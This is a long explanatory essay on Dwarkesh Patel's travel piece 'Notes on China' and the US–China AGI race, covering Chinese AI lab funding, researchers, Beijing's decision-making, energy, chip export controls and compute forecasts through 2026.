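# Dwarkesh Patel's "Notes on China" and the US–China AGI race

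## What Patel saw in China and what he left out

*Notes on China* is Dwarkesh Patel's travel essay about two weeks he spent in six places in China. He published it on the website of the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he interviews AI researchers, economists and historians at length. His guests in 2024 included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who discussed a race between the United States and China to build superhuman AI.

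The US–China race is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. The companies nearest to building it are called frontier labs, and their models are the best in the world or close to it. They need compute, the computing power that trains and runs the models, which people in the field often measure by the gigawatts of electricity the chips draw. The United States and its allies try to keep compute scarce in China through export controls, which limit the sale of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. ChinaTalk, a publication that has followed the controls throughout, counts rounds in October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. A race scenario is a written account of how competition between states or companies to build AGI could unfold.

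Patel went to China with the AI race in mind, but very little of what he reported is about AI. In *Notes on China*, the narrated version of the essay, Patel (2025) calls China the "biggest unknown variable" in AI and says he does not yet have the answer.

### When he went and when he wrote

Patel published the text of "Notes on China" in the last six days of 2024. It is the newest item on Dwarkesh Podcast's *Sitemap* for 2024, just above his interview with the physicist Adam Brown, *Adam Brown* (2024), which appeared on 26 December. The essay is easy to misdate because the narrated version went up on YouTube on 5 March 2025, and Dwarkesh Podcast's *Sitemap* for 2025 includes that version.

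Patel writes that he was in China "last month" and that he released an episode while he was there. The only one that fits is Patel's *Gwern Branwen* (2024), from 13 November, which puts the trip in November 2024. (The video opens with "last week" instead. That can't be right for March, and may come from an earlier draft.)

Patel does not mention the third round of US chip controls, which Washington issued between his trip and the end of the year. He also wrote before January 2025, when the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model and Chinese AI became front-page news in the West.

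### What he reports

Patel opens by writing that in construction, America subsidizes demand and restricts supply, while China does the reverse. His examples are American cities where every old house counts as a historic site and nobody can build, and Chinese "bridges to nowhere" and tower blocks that no one wants to live in. Patel doesn't explain the mechanism in the essay, but he had described one shortly before in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Review of 2 books*, based on a chapter by the economic writers Michael Pettis and Matthew Klein. Beijing sets a growth target early in the year, and officials meet it by telling state banks to lend for infrastructure, factories and housing, whether or not the projects are worth building. The banks' money comes from savers, who earn about 2 percent and face capital controls on moving it abroad. This gives builders cheap credit but leaves households with less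 to spend. Patel admitted that part of this confused him, because the theory is supposed to explain why China saves so much, yet a penalty on saving should make people save less.

Most of Patel's first-hand observations concern size. In Emeishan, a city of half a million, he walked into what looked like a large Buddhist temple and found that it was only the entrance to a larger one, which happened five or six times. The place had almost no other visitors, and a monk told him that donations had paid for it. In Chongqing, a city of more than 20 million built on many levels, he looked out from the tallest building and thought of the Hubble photograph in which every speck is a galaxy. From a twelve-hour train to Shanghai, he saw small paddy farms around clusters of five- to ten-storey blocks, in towns that seemed empty, though he couldn't get off to check. A Dwarkesh Podcast reader wrote that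 their family had replaced its village house with a ten-storey building, with one floor for each branch of the family, and that most of the floors are empty. The reader calls such buildings an investment and a way to own property in one's home village.

Patel heard contradictory things about politics. One person told him that the young are more nationalist than the generation that lived through Mao and the reforms, and that an election would produce a less liberal government than the present one. Another estimated that nationalists make up about 10 percent of the population, and said they are loud on the social network Weibo and annoy everyone else. A recent graduate of a top university said most classmates were apolitical. Patel saw hardly any portraits of Xi Jinping. People complained to him in public about the economy and the government, and one man in a restaurant discussed the odds of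 regime change.

Young people kept telling Patel that they felt stressed, and a musician in Chengdu was writing songs about it. A man who had come back from Australia said that friends with prestigious degrees were leaving Beijing and Shanghai, even though pay there can be double, because good jobs there meant working "9-9-6" (9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week). Patel didn't understand how China could have mass youth unemployment when its supply of young people was shrinking. People told him that there were plenty of menial jobs, which graduates refuse, but few of the jobs their degrees had prepared them for. A reader offered a simpler explanation. Today's unemployed graduates were born more than twenty years ago, and births fell sharply only in the last five to seven years, so the two problems concern different people.

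The Great Firewall, the state's system for blocking foreign websites, was the worst inconvenience of the trip. Unblocked sites also loaded slowly, even in good hotels. The better VPNs (services that bypass the blocks) connected perhaps three-quarters of the time and often crashed WeChat and Alipay, the apps a visitor needs for nearly everything. Patel and his editor finished a podcast episode by sending each other screenshots through the night. Getting online also takes up a good part of Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, another AI podcaster's report on two weeks in the country.

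The most lasting observation in "Notes on China" takes up one paragraph. An acquaintance introduced Patel to the chief executive of a company that makes life-science equipment. He used to travel 200 days a year repairing imported machines. In 2013 he began making his own, and he had just finished a $60 million factory an hour and a half from Shanghai. Patel asked him what was hardest about increasing production. Patel doesn't report what the hard part was, only that putting up the factory was easy, because many construction firms will do it reliably and add a dormitory for the workers.

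He also advises American presidents to praise Chinese people at every opportunity. A president should talk about brilliant Chinese staffers, a daughter who loves ancient Chinese dresses, and the struggle to learn Mandarin. The clips would spread on Chinese video sites, censors would find it odd to delete them, and each one would undercut the Communist Party's claim that the West wants to hold the Chinese people back. Similarly, he wants American universities to treat Chinese students as future leaders instead of "cash cows".

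The idea would take little effort and might do some good. But the party can point to more than rudeness to support its claim. In jasmi.news' *america against china against america*, a tech writer's account of a similar trip in August 2025, an AI researcher in Shenzhen says that China "feels bullied", and the writer came away thinking that export controls fuel the engineers' patriotic drive. A president who compliments Chinese engineers while restricting their chips will have trouble being believed. Patel doesn't address this problem and never mentions the controls.

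### The part about AI

Patel begins his section on technology and AI by warning readers that he is "extremely unconfident about what's actually happening". He says he is sharing tentative notes from a few conversations and has cut a good deal because he was not sure his first assessment was correct. The two points he kept are that investors and people at AI labs felt short of capital, and that the tech industry had not recovered from the government's 2021 crackdown. The chapter list for the audio edition, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Notes on China*, gives this section 80 seconds of a recording that lasts more than 17 minutes.

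*Notes on China* mentions AGI once, near the end, where Patel asks readers in China to write to him. He wants to understand how the political system will decide about mega projects, arms races and technology investment "at the brink of AGI". He doesn't mention electricity, chips or China's total compute, though he does give the price of a single American cluster. Later in 2025, Patel argued that Chinese power plants and factories could decide the race, so *Notes on China* is the wrong source for that view.

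### What a two-week trip can show

The essay ends with a reply to the blogger Noah Smith. Several friends had told Smith that if he visited China he would realize it did not want a war, and in Noahpinion's *How much can you really learn about a country from visiting it?* he explains why he disagrees. He argues that tourists will never talk to the people who decide on war and peace, who meet behind closed doors. The people tourists do meet are unrepresentative, especially if the tourists speak no Chinese, because they tend to speak some English and like foreigners. People who long for war are "probably not going to be at your hot pot party". Smith also argues that visitors see what they already believed. His example is Tim Urban, of the blog Wait But Why, who spent two weeks in Japan without speaking Japanese and came home with a theory of the hidden Japanese psyche. Smith thinks the ideas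 came from Ruth Benedict's old book on Japan, and that Urban sincerely believed he had discovered them himself. The China writer Dan Wang makes a similar complaint in *2025 letter* about reporters who parachute in, write up something that looks deranged, and leave without getting past caricature.

Patel concedes most of this. He agrees that nobody will learn about the risk of war or the state of the AI race from skylines and taxi drivers. People could learn about these from officials, researchers and chief executives, but anyone who can get a meeting with them can probably get a video call too. He concludes that people should make more calls, not that they should travel less. In his view, a trip changes what stands out to the traveller. He asked questions about China that he had never thought to ask about America.

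Smith had already conceded nearly the same point. His visits to Taiwan and Singapore made him wonder about street plans and housing, respectively, and he adds that finding the answers takes time and research. So the two disagree less than the framing suggests, and neither treats a visit as evidence about who is ahead in AI.

Smith's point about selection greatly weakens Patel's evidence on nationalism. The taxi drivers who beamed at Patel's companion were talking to a paying passenger who spoke Chinese and had told them he was from the United Kingdom, so their warmth isn't evidence of how they feel about the United States. The claim that an election would bring in more hardline nationalists came from one informant, and Patel could have heard it on a call. Even a perfect survey wouldn't answer Smith's main objection, which is that the public does not set policy on Taiwan or on chips. Patel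 did avoid just confirming what he expected, since he printed accounts that contradict each other and called them mixed. His two weeks of conversations also raise the good question of whether a Chinese government that answered to public opinion would be easier or harder for Washington to deal with, though only polling and history can help answer it.

The factory example holds up better against Smith's worry that visitors never meet the people who decide, because the chief executive of a company that has just built a plant would know whether building it was hard. Selection is still a problem, since foreign podcasters don't visit firms that failed to get a plant built. After visiting two manufacturers, the jasmi.news writer suspected that the bosses were hosting partly to show off the new China to friends from the diaspora. One satisfied owner is weak support for a claim about a whole economy,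 but outsiders can check that claim against construction times and costs. It also raises the question of whether putting up the building is the bottleneck, which an American visitor might not have thought to ask.

Smith's warning about preconceptions applies most clearly to the line about supply and demand. Patel doesn't describe seeing a bridge to nowhere or a temple being bulldozed. The bridges and the shoddy skyscrapers also appear in his review of Pettis and Klein, where they illustrate the two economists' thesis about wasted investment. Whether he read the chapter before or after the trip, the essay's most quotable sentence draws at least as much on his reading as on what he saw, and its value depends on whether Pettis and Klein are right.

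Patel says the trip changed his questions, and his later interviews fit that claim. In 2025 he interviewed the political scientist Victor Shih, with one chapter on how the Politburo Standing Committee makes decisions and another on the official in charge of AGI, which is close to what he had asked his readers for help with. His interview with Arthur Kroeber, whose book on the Chinese economy he had reviewed alongside Pettis and Klein's, went further into the economy and included a chapter on what foreigners get wrong about China. But he had discussed the race with Aschenbrenner months before the trip, and he says he went because of AI. The trip may have strengthened an existing interest, and he might have done those interviews anyway.

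### What readers objected to

No one seems to have published a full-length reply to the essay. It appears in reading lists such as jatan.space's *Gaining context on China and its rise*, and the useful criticism is in the comments under the essay itself.

The longest argument there is about cameras. Patel saw them everywhere, even in back alleys, and could not think why, because "there's no crime". One reader answered that petty crime was very bad ten or fifteen years ago and that the police used the cameras to bring it down, which would mean crime is low because of the cameras. Someone who had lived in Xiamen for twenty years disagreed, saying that street crime had never been bad there and that the authorities simply like control. Others remembered being pickpocketed in Beijing, Shenzhen and Zhuhai, or losing seven bicycles in two years, and one of them dated the improvement to the run-up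 to the 2008 Olympics. Nobody offered figures, but if crime fell that early, cameras installed later deserve less of the credit. Another reader suggested that the cameras are there because their makers take police procurement officers out to nice meals and because surveillance doubles as a jobs program.

Other commenters criticized Patel's search for public intellectuals. He had asked young people for the Chinese equivalents of Jordan Peterson, Joe Rogan, Lex Fridman and Sam Harris, and concluded that such figures hardly exist there. One reader objected that a podcaster asked to name intellectuals will name other podcasters. The complaint has some force. According to jasmi.news, the word heard most often on the 2025 trip was *neijuan*, or "involution", which means competition that takes ever more effort for no more reward. An online intellectual named Liu Zhongjing reportedly adapted it from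 an anthropologist's book about Indonesian rice farming, and Chinese social media users made it a common word in 2020. Its spread shows that China has some appetite for big ideas about society, despite the censorship of people who supply them.

The most important objection to the AI material is that Patel's contacts in China are unrepresentative. A reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast pointed out that Patel belongs to the part of American society that has gained most over two decades, while his natural counterparts in China, investors and software people, have lost most in the past few years. They have reason to be gloomy, and a visitor like Patel finds them easiest to meet and sympathize with, so American readers get an exaggerated impression of the gloom. The August 2025 trip complicates this. Those travellers were also tech writers and met much the same class of people, but they found spirits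 high. The Shenzhen researcher joked that 9-9-6 had become "007", midnight to midnight, all week, and said that his lab did not think about risks at all. The change in mood could be due to DeepSeek's success between the two visits, or to the later group hearing more from people who build technology, whereas Patel had heard mostly from people who invest in it.

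## Money, talent and the state in Chinese AI

When Patel talked with Chinese AI labs and their investors, he was most surprised by how short of capital the labs were. His Dwarkesh Podcast essay gives the example of Moonshot AI, one of China's best labs and the maker of the Kimi chatbot. The Beijing company had raised $1 billion at a valuation of $3 billion. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, planned to spend $3–4 billion on a single new cluster of chips for training models, which is roughly what investors thought all of Moonshot was worth.

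The comparison is loose, because one number is a company's value and the other is an equipment bill. But the gap mattered, because a lab has to pay bills like that to train frontier models.

### Why investors held back

Investors in a startup need it to raise more money later, then list on a stock exchange or find a buyer, and then hold its price. Patel heard that in China each of these steps could fail: the next funding round was uncertain, the government might cancel the listing, and the stock market had done terribly for years. Because these risks compound, investors will pay little for a stake in even a very good lab, so the lab raises less money for each share it sells. One venture capitalist asked Patel, half joking, for help getting his money out of the country.

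Patel traces the mood to the 2021 crackdown on tech companies but doesn't describe the crackdown. Arthur Kroeber, a founding partner of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics, explained its origins to Patel in *Why China's manufacturing economy is dominating*. In November 2020 Beijing stopped a gigantic listing by Ant, the financial arm of the e-commerce company Alibaba, because Ant's plans reminded officials of American finance in the years before the financial crisis. Regulators then barred the other internet companies from entering some businesses, including financial technology and telehealth. For about twenty years before that, the companies had faced almost no rules except political censorship. Kroeber thinks share prices fell far more than the lost revenue justified. If he is right, fear of further intervention hurt valuations more than the rules did, which supports Patel's account.

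The labs' shortage of money still seems odd in a country that saves so much. Victor Shih, a political scientist at UC San Diego who studies China's elite politics and its banks, gave Patel part of an answer in *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*. The state banks that hold those savings lend where the government wants more output. To get a loan, a firm needs a ministry's expert panel to vouch for its technology and must then show that it can make the product, but it never has to make a profit. Local governments also borrow to run seed funds for startups, which Shih connects especially with hardware. This system suits a robot factory better than a chatbot lab, so the state could spend heavily on technology while Moonshot's investors felt poor.

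### After DeepSeek

DeepSeek's R1 model showed in January 2025 that a Chinese lab could get close to the frontier without venture capital. Kroeber described the company as the project of a hedge fund owner in Hangzhou, outside any state program, and had seen reports that its sudden success caused some unease in Beijing. Shih also thought its money was mainly private. DeepSeek's success is consistent with Patel's account because the company never depended on the investors he had been talking to. It took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised more than $7 billion in its first round, according to Dina (2026) in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in a controlling share himself, and the main outside backers were the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL.

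R1 did not immediately bring in money for everyone else. According to CnTechPost's *Moonshot nears completion of new funding round, valuation surpasses $10 billion* (2026), Moonshot's two latest rounds came to just over $1.2 billion by February 2026, a record for the previous year among Chinese developers of large models. That is barely more than the $1 billion Patel had quoted, so his claim held up for about a year after he made it.

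Patel's figure for Moonshot AI's valuation was out of date within months. In May, Moonshot was closing a $2 billion round at a valuation above $20 billion, about seven times its valuation sixteen months earlier, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot AI’s $20bn valuation seals one of China’s fastest AI funding trajectories* (2026). Bloomberg's *China’s Moonshot AI Seeks $30 Billion Value in New Funding Talks* (2026) reported that by June it was seeking its third financing in six months, at a $30 billion valuation. Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026) put its valuation in October at $50 billion, nearly seventeen times Patel's figure.

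DeepSeek raised even more. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* described an October round of nearly $16 billion, and Radar Digital's *DeepSeek reportedly raised US$ 15 billion with Tencent and CATL* (2026) reported that the company was valued at about $75 billion before the new money. That round would pay for at least four clusters like xAI's at the price Patel gave.

The conditions in Patel's explanation also changed, as labs could now raise their next round and go public. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and its rival MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong, according to Value The Markets' *Moonshot AI Achieves $4.8 Billion Valuation Amid Growing Investor Interest*. By September 2026 Z.ai had a market value of $66 billion, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, told his staff in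 late 2025 that the company held more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.45 billion) in cash and was in no hurry to list. Less than a year later, it had filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing.

The government can still block a deal that would let investors cash out. To meet the conditions for its filing, Moonshot had to move its legal home from offshore to mainland China. *Mandate of AI*, an essay on a tour of Chinese labs in spring 2026, recounts that regulators also blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a startup that makes AI agents. An investor can now hope for a Hong Kong listing but can't count on selling to an American company. The political risk Patel described remains, but investors no longer demand much of a discount for it.

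Sacra's *Moonshot AI* puts Moonshot's October valuation at about fifty times its annualized revenue in August. Monthly users of Kimi, its chatbot, had fallen 55 percent to roughly 9 million by the end of 2025, as DeepSeek gained users. Moonshot has since come to earn more abroad than at home. But its models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and Dina (2026), in *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise*, points out that open-weight AI loses money.

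The state has also invested in two labs that had already been built up with private money. The state-owned carrier China Mobile joined Moonshot's May funding round, and The Information reports that DeepSeek's new investors include some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions.

American labs still spend much more than Chinese labs on at least one item, training environments, which are simulated tasks on which a model practices. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the American institute Ai2, writes in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that he had heard of Anthropic or OpenAI paying more than $10 million for a single environment, and that their total spending on environments ran to hundreds of millions of dollars a year. When he asked Chinese labs in spring 2026 whether they bought environments, they told him that the quality from local suppliers was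 poor and that it was often better to build their own. Their researchers spend a good deal of time doing so.

Lambert also found every lab desperate for more Nvidia chips, which US export controls restrict, and he thought they would obviously buy them if they could. This is a different problem from the shortage of money Patel heard about in 2024. Money could become the constraint again if chips became easy to get, because the labs would have to spend on the same scale as American labs to buy them.

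### The people who build the models

On talent, Patel says only that many of the people he met seemed gifted and hard-working. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, got a closer look when he and Lambert spent nine days with a group visiting labs in four cities around the end of April 2026. In Interconnected's *ChinAI Mood* (2026), he estimates that the group talked to researchers from about 85 percent of the leading labs.

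Many of the core researchers they met had the title of intern. Most of these were doctoral students in their mid-twenties who stay a year or two and get the same access to data and chips as full-time staff. Labs told Xu that the field moves too fast for experience in older kinds of AI to count for much. The students' supervisors benefit too, because universities lack the compute to test the students' ideas and the labs allow joint publication. Lambert says OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, don't offer internships.

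Most of the interns had studied only at Chinese universities, which weakens Patel's case for courting Chinese students in America. His case is stronger for founders and senior researchers. Yang studied AI at Carnegie Mellon before he founded Moonshot. Zhang Chi, whom Che interviewed in *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*, earned his doctorate at UCLA, worked at ByteDance and now teaches at Peking University.

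Lambert thinks the culture of Chinese labs suits building large models, which takes a lot of unglamorous work and often means dropping a brilliant idea for the good of the model. He thinks Chinese researchers accept this more readily than Americans, who get ahead by speaking up for their own work. Some lab leaders want to encourage more original research, but others doubt this can happen soon without changes to education and incentives.

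A reader who works at one of the labs commented under Lambert's article that rivalry between Chinese labs is real and that people may have hidden it from a visitor. The reader also doubted that strong engineering alone would produce superintelligence, because the engineering mindset and power tend to override questions of science, politics and morality.

The group had better access than Patel did, but the same selection problem. In Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, another member of the group warns that the people they met were trying hard to make a good impression, and reports that a Beijing newspaper used the visit as proof of Chinese innovation. Xu and Lambert also saw many of the same people together, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

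The interns' backgrounds are harder to fake than team spirit, and they suggest that China can now train many of its own AI researchers. They don't show that China has more or better researchers than the United States. In May 2025, the security company Recorded Future (2025) judged that China trailed or had no clear lead in talent and funding. Zhang, who has worked inside a Chinese lab more recently, thinks the gap with the American frontier is growing.

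### Who would decide

Patel ends his essay by asking how Beijing will make decisions about AGI. In 2025 he put that question to Shih, who began his answer with Ding Xuexiang. Ding sits on the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee, runs the Central Science and Technology Commission, and heads the office of the cybersecurity commission that Xi Jinping chairs. In a speech at Davos, Ding had argued that China should invest in AI but shouldn't go all out before it knows where the brakes are. Shih took this argument seriously, and he thinks the party fears that somebody, abroad or in its own ranks, will use AI to take away its power.

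Decisions of this size now go through the party's "leading small groups." Xi chairs the important ones, and nearly everyone else there ranks below him. Staff give him a briefing book of options beforehand, no one dares to argue, and his choice becomes policy. A national AGI project would involve several officials' responsibilities, since the planning agency oversees power plants and a vice premier other than Ding oversees investment. Xi would have to create a new group or give Ding unusual powers.

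Shih expected the party to place people inside agencies and companies who could stop a system, rather than create a new group, and he was almost certain that DeepSeek already had such a team. Patel objected that Beijing had reacted to DeepSeek with enthusiasm and that Xi had met Liang. Shih agreed that the government would pour in money and help with chips, but thought it would still want a person to check everything.

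Patel put this view to Kroeber, who respected it but disagreed. Kroeber compared AI to the internet in the 1990s, when many people in the West thought the internet would bring down authoritarian governments. Beijing bet that it could adopt the technology and still control it, and was right. Kroeber expects Beijing to make the same bet on AI and therefore to develop it quickly. He called this a hunch and said that the party's political calculations were more Shih's area of expertise than his.

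Kroeber and Shih both think Beijing wants powerful AI and wants to control it. They differ over how confident the party is in its controls. If officials trust the methods they used on the internet, those controls need not slow AI development. If they think AI could escape those methods, Shih's caution will matter more as models improve. The evidence from 2026 favors Kroeber so far. Labs are growing quickly with state money, and Lambert saw no sign of top officials influencing technical decisions. But Shih was talking about what happens when a system threatens the party, which hasn't happened yet.

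Patel had suggested that Beijing might give all the country's scarce chips to one lab, since the cost of training a leading model was rising about fourfold a year. Kroeber ruled this out, with much more confidence than he had in his first prediction. He argued that Huawei, ByteDance, Alibaba and the phone maker Xiaomi all have their own revenue and friends in government, and that national monopolies almost never happen in China. Patel said this might lower his estimate of China's chances. A year later Lambert found no master plan, and even the food-delivery company Meituan was building its own general-purpose models.

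### What might make Beijing race

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, also wrote about a two-week trip to China, in "Why a US AI 'Manhattan Project' could backfire". Much like Patel, he described capable labs with little funding and a state without much will to race. When he asked people what might push Beijing to race, most said they didn't know. One suggestion was that a prominent AI project led by the US government would do it fastest, especially if its declared aim was American dominance. Todd concluded that Americans who want to keep their lead should avoid announcing such a project and hope that things stay as they are. If they went ahead anyway, they would need much stricter export controls.

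His warning applied to an actual proposal, since a US congressional commission had recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* argues that the commission gave no substantive evidence that China was racing for AGI. His reasoning is plausible, because a public American sprint would show Chinese leaders how much Washington values AGI. But the forecast of how they would react is based on a suggestion from private conversations, and most of the people Todd asked wouldn't guess.

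Washington has since taken a partial step in that direction with the Genesis Mission, a federal effort to apply AI to science that President Trump set up by executive order. A commentator at China-US Focus sees it as a bid to solidify American dominance in AI but thinks the comparison with the Manhattan Project doesn't fit. The mission is therefore a weak test of Todd's theory.

Todd's account of funding is out of date for the same reasons as Patel's, but his account of the state's will has held up better. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which tells the country to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". However, the phrase comes at the end of a list that also includes robots and swarms, and the next sentence is about putting models to use in industry. The Politburo first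 used the term in spring 2023, according to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a debate between an imagined believer and skeptic. The skeptic adds that an earlier state AI "megaproject" spent only $300 million, spread over dozens of small research projects.

Metacast's May 2026 podcast discussion *China's Not the Problem. We Are* likewise describes China as wanting efficient AI in wide use, partly to make up for labor shortages, and the United States as putting AGI first. Some Chinese labs have other ambitions, though. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang repeatedly told investors in the spring that he is still pursuing AGI. He now has billions of dollars for that work, some of it from the state, so Beijing could end up funding a race to AGI without having decided to enter one.

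## Does China win if AGI comes slowly?

After *Notes on China*, Patel turned to power plants and chip factories in a 2025 essay with Romeo Dean, who writes AI scenarios at a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. Patel and Dean (2025), in *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, ask what it would take to build a gigawatt of AI datacenters every week, as Sam Altman of OpenAI says he wants to, and what that would mean for the United States and China. Their reasoning about China has four premises:

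1. China is the leading maker of everything an AI datacenter needs except chips, including solar panels, transformers and switchgear.
2. Its chip companies will eventually catch up, so export controls can't preserve the American lead forever.
3. AI chips lose their value in about three years and a datacenter takes only a year or two to build, so the race may start afresh every three years.
4. There is no software-only intelligence explosion before 2030. This would be very fast progress caused by AI improving AI software, without waiting for new factories or power plants.

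If all four hold, the race becomes a contest of industrial scale, and China may lead it in the 2030s. Patel and Dean asked, "Why doesn't China just win by default?" and wrote that they had no hard conclusions. They thought the controls might hold China back until 2028 or even the end of the decade, but couldn't see why that would matter afterwards.

### Panels and power

By Patel and Dean's figures, China makes 1 terawatt (1,000 GW) of solar panels a year, while the United States makes 20 GW and only assembles them from Chinese cells. Because of night and winter, a panel averages 15–25 percent of its peak output, so a datacenter that draws 1 GW around the clock needs 4–7 GW of panels and a lot of batteries. A year's production of panels could therefore power about 140–250 GW of datacenters in China's case and about 3–5 GW in the United States'.

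For comparison, the world is adding about 30 GW of AI compute in 2026, according to Dylan Patel (no relation), founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. He gave this estimate in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, an August 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel.

The size of China's lead is uncertain. In another 2025 interview, *China is killing the US on energy*, Patel put China's panel output at 20 times America's, not 50. But even 20 times 20 GW of panels would power more datacenters than the world is adding in 2026. Patel and Dean also write that China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and that its generation is growing more than ten times as fast. They suggest that China's state grid company could build power wherever Alibaba or Tencent wanted a datacenter, while American companies compete for existing capacity.

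China leads in manufacturing, but that lead will decide the race only if a shortage of solar panels or power holds America back. Casey Handmer, whose company Terraform Industries works on turning solar power into synthetic fuel, doubts that such a shortage will. When Patel asked him why China wouldn't win by default, Handmer asked whether Patel thought China was better at allocating capital. Handmer considers China's high-speed railways a sign that it allocates capital badly. Patel answered that poor allocation hadn't hampered the carmaker BYD or the battery maker CATL, and that China had bet on solar, which Handmer considers the key to future growth. Handmer conceded that the Chinese might be "accidentally correct".

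That part of his reply is weak. Pettis and Klein would probably call China's spare solar factories wasted investment, but the factories will be there if AI needs them. Handmer is more convincing on costs. Chips make up so much of a datacenter's cost that even a 200 percent tariff on Chinese panels would hardly matter, and he doubts that a lack of panel factories will ever delay American AI. He thought the American solar industry was about five years behind and could build a complete supply chain in two. Patel objected that many of Handmer's predictions assume an effort on the scale of a world war.

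Patel and Dean's own numbers support Handmer on cost. Power generation is only about 7 percent of a datacenter's cost, so a company in a hurry can afford to pay double for it. Connecting a large new power source to the American grid takes more than five years, and some companies avoid the wait by building gas plants beside their datacenters.

Dylan Patel made the same case in more detail when he spoke to Dwarkesh Patel in March 2026, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. His firm, SemiAnalysis, tracks more than 16 makers of gas-fired generating equipment, some of which adapt airplane or ship engines, and has counted hundreds of gigawatts of orders for datacenters. He thinks batteries and plants that run only at peak hours could free another 200 GW, about a fifth of the American grid, although the regulation would be difficult. If the price of power doubled, running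 an Nvidia H100 chip would cost $1.50 an hour instead of $1.40.

The power plants on order still have to be built, and that takes workers. OpenAI's 1.2 GW site in Abilene, Texas, has more than 5,000. At that rate, 100 GW would take 417,000 workers, and the US has 800,000 electricians. Dylan Patel calls labor a "humongous constraint". He expects companies to ease it by ordering prebuilt sections of datacenters from Asian factories, including Chinese ones, so China's industrial strength could speed up American construction while the two countries still trade. Local politics may be harder to get around. By August he was talking about a datacenter ban in New York and moratoriums in Texas.

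Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, is much more impressed by China's energy supply. In April 2026 he told Patel that America is short of energy, while China has so much that fully powered datacenters stand empty. He argued that China could therefore make up for older chips by using four or ten times as many. Huang wants to sell chips to China, which gives him a reason to say that export controls are pointless. His argument requires China to have the extra chips. When Patel asked how many Huawei had shipped, Huang said "millions". If the empty datacenters exist, they suggest that China has enough power for AI but too few chips to use it.

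### When China's chipmakers catch up

The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them in volume, and the controls keep them out of China. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is therefore limited to an older 7-nanometer process. Huang thinks chips made this way are about as good as Nvidia's H100 generation.

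In March, Dylan Patel expected that by 2030 China would be making the type of lithography machine that preceded EUV entirely on its own, perhaps 100 a year, though he called that number a shot in the dark. He also expected it to have working EUV machines by then, but not many. ASML took five to seven years to go from that stage to mass production. At that pace, China would be mass-producing EUV machines in the second half of the 2030s.

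China can still make a lot of worse chips before then. Dylan Patel estimated in August that China added 30–35 percent of the world's new AI compute in 2022 and now adds less than 10 percent. Much of its current supply is smuggled chips, chips that Taiwan's TSMC unknowingly made for Huawei, and high-bandwidth memory from Samsung. Dylan Patel expects China to have at most 30 GW in 2028, out of more than 200 GW worldwide.

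After that, Chinese output could rise steeply. Dwarkesh Patel asked whether China could add 50 GW in 2029, and Dylan Patel called that "completely reasonable", counting some foreign chips. But if most of the chips were Chinese, the 50 GW would be equivalent to only about 20 GW of American ones.

Patel suggested the 50 GW figure, so it's a guess that an expert accepted, not a forecast from a model. Dylan Patel expects the world to add 90–100 GW in 2029. If that total includes China's 50 GW, China would have about 30 percent of new computing power even after the discount for quality, close to its share in 2022. The controls would then have set China back most of a decade, and Patel and Dean's guess about when the controls would stop working would be about right.

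### Whether the race restarts every three years

Patel and Dean mean that better chips make old ones obsolete after three years, not that the old ones break. But old chips are still in demand. An H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to run if its owner spreads the cost over five years. By March 2026, AI labs were signing two- to three-year contracts for used ones at up to $2.40 an hour. New chips are scarce, and today's models do more valuable work on the same hardware, so Dylan Patel thinks an H100 is worth more than it was three years ago. Dwarkesh Patel himself suggested that a chip's useful life might be longer than five years. While the shortage lasts, America's old chips still add useful computing power.

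But compute is growing so fast that missing the early years matters less than it seems. The chips that companies are installing in 2026 do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, and they add more gigawatts each year, so most of the world's computing power is always recent. A country that could match America's yearly additions would nearly catch up within a few years, however far behind it started, but China has difficulty reaching that rate.

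Several other advantages outlast a generation of chips. Power plants last about thirty years and datacenter buildings fifteen to twenty, which helps China. Lithography machines last at least ten years, which helps America and its allies. Making a gigawatt of Nvidia's newest chips in a year takes three and a half EUV lithography machines. Dylan Patel counts 250–300 of these machines in use and expects about 700 by 2030.

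Revenue from current models can also fund the training of later ones. Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt of compute that costs it $10–15 million, and it can spend the difference on training. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), an article on Interconnects, describes the long-run gap between open and closed models as more about economics than ability. Chinese labs don't have the compute to serve customers on Anthropic's scale, so they can't earn at that rate even with a good model.

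Know-how is harder to keep in one country, because researchers move and publish. But a leading American lab uses about half its compute for research, where staff test ideas before a big training run. Many of the results stay inside the company. If AI starts doing much of this research, a lead in compute will produce better automated researchers as well as better models, and waiting for the next generation of chips won't help a rival much.

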